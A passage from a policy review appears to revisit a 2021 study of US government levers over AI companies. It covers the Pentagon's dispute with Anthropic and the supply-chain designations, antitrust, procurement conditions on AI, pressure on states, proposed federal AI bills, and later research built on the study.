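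At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

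It is unclear whether the Act would have allowed this, and no court had to decide. Commerce's rules for priority orders let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell Claude without the two restrictions. The Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same model on different terms, because the restrictions were contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The threat was quite unlike the uses Fischer and colleagues had considered, since the military already had the model and wanted fewer conditions on it, not a larger supply.

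On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Lawfare wrote that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. The formal designation, dated 3 March, used a law that lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive computer systems if an adversary might sabotage those systems. The Pentagon made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

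Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the sabotage law. The Pentagon's only written case was a four-page memorandum. By then its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only argument left was that they distrusted Anthropic. Lin also thought Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the designation, because using it would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

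The ruling did not remove the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes the same negotiator, Emil Michael, saying on 3 September that the company was still a designated risk. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he and Judge Neomi Rao had already suggested in May that the unpredictability of AI models and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation.

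On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won against one designation and lost against the other.

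The episode counts against the 2021 rating even though Hegseth never used the Act. Fischer and colleagues treat the threat of an antitrust suit as a lever in itself, so a threat to use the Defense Production Act should count as one too. The government eventually chose a procurement power instead, which isn't among their ten levers.

### Antitrust

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, the abuse of monopoly power, and mergers that would reduce competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it for the federal government, and courts can impose fines or break up companies. For national security, the government could either act against a dominant AI company, to encourage competition and lower the prices the government pays, or leave the company alone, in return for its help or because a large American company might compete better with Chinese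 ones.

Either bargain would be legally difficult. Since the late 1970s, the dominant view has been that antitrust exists only to protect consumers from anticompetitive conduct. If the government settles a case through a court order, a judge must find that the settlement is in the public interest, and it is unclear whether security counts. Fischer and colleagues also considered more aggressive uses of antitrust, such as obtaining a company's AI patents through a settlement, but thought these legally doubtful and likely to cause open conflict with the industry.

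"AI Policy Levers" said that the government had taken no major action against a large software company since the Microsoft case ended in 2001. This was already out of date, because the Justice Department had sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and the FTC had sued Facebook that December. Google lost in August 2024. In September 2025 the judge refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, but banned exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The Justice Department had earlier wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025. The FTC also sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. The official justification for each suit was protecting competition, which fits the report's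 forecast.

The clearest sign of security-based leniency came in June 2025, when the Justice Department settled its suit against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks, a competing maker of networking equipment. Axios reported that American intelligence officials had pressed for the deal because they wanted a stronger competitor to the Chinese company Huawei. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House also ordered a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to remove legal theories that might burden AI innovation. The review could also help AI companies, but its stated purpose was economic.

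By 2026 the debate had shifted to whether AI companies could cooperate on safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

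Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, and the law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A private agreement to slow down would be much riskier. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, and they treat agreements to limit output as illegal without weighing their benefits. Informal reassurance from the Justice Department would not fully protect the companies, because private plaintiffs bring at least 90% of antitrust cases and can win three times their losses.

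The Defense Production Act may offer a way round this. Under Title VII, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust suits. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general must conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in August 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Fischer and colleagues mention voluntary agreements in their chapter on the Act and the antitrust exemption in a footnote to an appendix, but they never apply either to cooperation among AI companies. It is uncertain whether safety talks would qualify, but the companies could reasonably argue that they do, because the Act defines national defence broadly and includes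 protecting critical infrastructure.

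## What the report left out and how researchers have used it

The biggest gap in the 2021 list is procurement, meaning government purchases and the conditions attached to them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, and the government then used procurement law to exclude the company. Fischer and colleagues discuss buying only in their chapter on research funding, where they describe how the Defense Department gets a new system built. The department identifies something the armed forces can't yet do, invites companies to compete, and refines its requirements while the winner develops and tests the product. The research budget pays for this work but not for finished systems, and their account stops at about the point where the department would start buying them.

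A company has usually finished training a frontier model for its commercial customers before the government gets it, so the company and the government bargain mainly over permitted uses, data handling and what the company must disclose.

Fischer and colleagues probably left contract requirements out of the 2021 study because their search for levers was not systematic. The study's limits don't explain the omission, since contract requirements are domestic, formal, direct and based on existing law. Fischer and colleagues themselves list them as a formal lever for later research, separately from the government's purchasing power, which they list as informal or indirect.

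The report also left technical standards, testing, certification and tax incentives for later. Some of these have since become important. The CHIPS Act gave companies a 25% tax credit for investing in chip factories, and Congress raised it to 35% in July 2025. Companies must negotiate with the Commerce Department to get a grant, but those that qualify for the credit can claim it without negotiating.

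Informal pressure, which is not among the report's ten levers, has also mattered. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, although no law required it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October 2026, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

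### The eight questions applied to AI procurement

The White House budget office sets the main rules for how civilian agencies buy AI. In April 2025 it told them to avoid depending on a single AI supplier, to prefer American AI, and to stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without permission. On 23 July Trump issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the large language models agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. In December the budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to write these principles into their buying procedures.

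The first of the eight questions in the 2021 template is which national security objective a lever serves. Two of the uses fit the listed objectives: the preference for American suppliers strengthens the domestic industry, and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause keeps AI available to the armed forces. The neutrality order fits none of the six objectives, because it concerns what models tell their users and does not involve a foreign rival. A researcher who followed the template strictly would not count the order as a use of the lever.

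The legal basis is a 1949 law that lets the president set purchasing policies to make government more economical and efficient. Courts have interpreted it broadly, but within limits. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington allowed Jimmy Carter to make contractors follow wage and price guidelines, because this could plausibly reduce the government's costs. In 2022 and 2023 several appeals courts found that Joe Biden probably could not use the same law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

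The neutrality order is easier to defend because it concerns the product agencies are buying. It would be harder to defend if officials demanded changes to the models a company sells to other customers. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

Many officials share the decisions. In its 2024 review of agency powers, the Center for American Progress ranks the budget office among the most important White House bodies for AI because it carries out the president's policies and contains the office that reviews regulations. The General Services Administration negotiates deals for the whole government, while individual agencies sign and enforce contracts. The Pentagon sets its own terms for military systems. Congress can also intervene. The December 2025 defence act included provisions on how the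 military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The rules mainly affect the few companies that sell frontier models, along with the cloud providers and resellers that supply those models to agencies. They could also affect ordinary users if a company finds it cheaper to change its general model than to maintain a separate one for the government.

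The US government has long used procurement to shape technology. CSET's *The Policy Playbook*, a 2023 guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, credits the Defense Department's demand for chips with largely creating the American semiconductor industry. It also describes a 2019 defence act that barred federal agencies from using equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, or from working with vendors that used it.

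Federal buying doesn't always steer the market. In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to promote the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the government obtain the keys. It ordered thousands of phones containing the chip, but few other customers wanted one. In the early 1960s, by contrast, military and space programmes bought almost all the integrated circuits that American companies made. Frontier AI is closer to the Clipper case, because private customers buy far more of it than the government does.

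The US government already sets conditions on the AI it buys and will probably do so again. Procurement conditions would therefore sit beside research funding, investment restrictions and export controls at the top of the 2021 likelihood ranking. In that ranking, offering money or controlling borders was much more likely than telling American AI companies what to do. Procurement conditions would weaken that pattern, because they offer companies money for following the government's requirements.

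The main barrier is that a supplier can refuse. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to provide their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for the first year. Losing such a contract would barely reduce a company's immediate revenue, though it may reduce later sales and other customers' confidence. The neutrality order increases the risk for suppliers, because a company that fails to correct a breach must pay for its model's removal if the agency ends the contract.

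Neutrality is also hard to measure, and the December guidance partly avoids the problem by relying on documents. Suppliers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a description of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies can also ask for more, including details of training and tests for bias. Most large developers already publish much of the required minimum, so complying may require little change to their models. But the documents give the government another source of information about private AI. Fischer and colleagues found only one, research funding.

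Further research should first examine whether federal procurement conditions have changed the AI models that everyone uses or only the versions sold to agencies. Nobody outside the companies can readily tell, and the answer determines whether procurement shapes AI development or just the government's own software.

The 2021 template treats each lever separately, so it misses how levers work together. In less than four months in 2026, the government threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, excluded it as a supplier and then used export controls against its newest models. Officials gave different reasons for each step, so the steps may not have been a single campaign. Even so, a company deciding whether to accept a contract term must consider what else the government could do to it. Fischer and colleagues note in their antitrust chapter that the government and technology companies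 depend on each other, but none of the template's eight questions covers this.

### Pressure on states and bills in Congress

The federal government can also use funding to influence AI policy by putting pressure on states. The White House's 2025 action plan told the budget office to work with agencies that have discretionary AI funding, so that they would consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. A December 2025 order went further. It told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened states with such laws with the loss of some money from a $42 billion broadband programme. This pressure would help AI developers by discouraging state rules they dislike.

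Its legal basis is doubtful. Congress controls federal spending, and agencies generally need its permission to attach new conditions to funding. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised him to do so. In July 2025 the Senate had also voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

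Conditions on state laws are at least easier to check than conditions on how recipients use AI. State laws are public, but agencies may never learn how a recipient is using an AI tool because, according to *One Bad NOFO?*, they tend to monitor grants for fraud more than they examine performance in depth.

New legislation, which the 2021 study also excluded, could change the government's options much more. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals before Congress in December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the White House's approach.

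Democratic representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the Republican Jay Obernolte as its sponsor, but he has not formally joined the new version. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent evaluators, but would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would in effect give a proper legal basis to the licensing system that the administration has improvised from export controls and informal requests.

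The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research.

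Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Passage is also uncertain. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto a bill, and in November 2026 he said he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

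### How researchers have used the list

The clearest evidence that researchers have used the report is in a literature review, Maas (2023), *Advanced AI Governance*. Its list of general levers available to the US government contains the report's ten levers in the same order, then adds nationalisation and presidential emergency powers. Matthijs Maas had also commented on the 2021 report before publication. His review puts procurement law in a separate list of powers that any legislature could use, and also covers AI developers, chip suppliers, activists and international organisations. It doesn't reproduce the report's likelihood ratings.

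Teachers and students have used the study in a similar way. *Policy Papers*, a reading page from HAIST, a Harvard student group on AI safety, lists it first among the sources on government tools in its introductory section. The page calls it a high-level overview of the federal government's options and doesn't mention the ranking. A list of AI policy ideas that circulated among governance researchers in 2023 also included it among a few recommended sources on levers in general. These readers seem to have valued the study more as an inventory than as a forecast.

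None of this shows that the report influenced policy, though several of its authors moved into jobs where they could use what they knew. Saif Khan worked on the National Security Council staff and advised the commerce secretary, Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Allan Dafoe joined Google DeepMind. Their careers are evidence of expertise, but not evidence that any official read the report or changed a decision because of it.

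### Later maps of government power

CSET's list is the broadest alternative, with 15 levers for emerging technology in general. Nine act directly, including procurement, infrastructure, and taxes and trade. The other six make the direct levers more effective, for example through international coalitions and information sharing. CSET judges each direct lever by whether it drives innovation, impedes adversaries or promotes safe deployment in line with democratic values. Procurement is one of only two direct levers that serve all three goals.

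The third goal corrects a weakness in the 2021 study, whose objectives are all about gaining an advantage over a rival. CSET also pays more attention to conflicts between levers. For instance, export controls may slow an adversary but make it harder to agree on international safety standards. The guide's breadth leaves less room for legal detail. It groups export controls, sanctions and investment screening under one heading, although they are based on different laws and involve different officials. It doesn't rate how likely the government is to use each lever. Its endnotes don't cite the 2021 study, though Jason Matheny and Helen Toner are thanked in both works for their help.

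Three works from 2024 take narrower approaches:

- The Institute for Law and AI examined whether existing laws could support federal oversight of frontier models. It considered the Defense Production Act's power to demand information, which the 2021 study had missed, as well as emergency powers and consumer protection law.
- The Center for American Progress organised its review by agency and looked for existing powers to address AI's effects on areas such as work, housing and finance. National security was not its main concern.
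- Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in "Soft Nationalization" that the government was unlikely to take over AI companies outright, but would gain control gradually by combining several levers.

The 2021 report didn't consider the levers together, and "Soft Nationalization" best addresses this. Gradual government control looks more plausible now than it did in 2021 because the government has taken a stake in Intel and acted against Anthropic, although courts have limited some of those actions.

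Another collection applied the idea to the United Kingdom. Markus Anderljung, one of the 2021 authors, suggested the project and helped with it. The collection covers powers over information, agreements between companies, ownership and funding. Its author thought the first two mattered most for advanced AI. It relies on public documents, so it contains little about how officials would use these powers.

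### The questions still open

Fischer and colleagues suggested four topics for further research: additional US government levers, the levers American companies have over their government, the levers of other governments, and those of foreign companies. Researchers have made the most progress on additional US government levers and less on the levers of other governments. Maas lists only three types of lever for China (AI regulations, standards and its work in international institutions), compared with more than a dozen for the United States.

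One neglected part of the third theme is what other governments can do to American companies. In September 2025, China's competition regulator said Nvidia had violated antitrust law, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying its chips. A foreign government can therefore weaken an American export policy even when it allows sales.

The power of companies also deserves more attention. Fischer and colleagues asked how businesses might shape, deter or resist government controls, and what determines their attitude to those controls. Anthropic has since refused contract terms, sued the government and negotiated the end of an export order, with different results each time. AI companies and their investors also fund political campaigns, and Hashim and colleagues expect them to spend far more on the 2028 election than they did on the 2026 midterms.

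Foreign companies' influence over their own governments remains the least developed of the four themes. Chinese chipmakers and AI developers may want different things, because restrictions on Nvidia's sales help chipmakers but hurt developers that need computing power. Without knowing which group has more influence in Beijing, American officials can't easily predict how China will respond when they tighten or loosen export controls.
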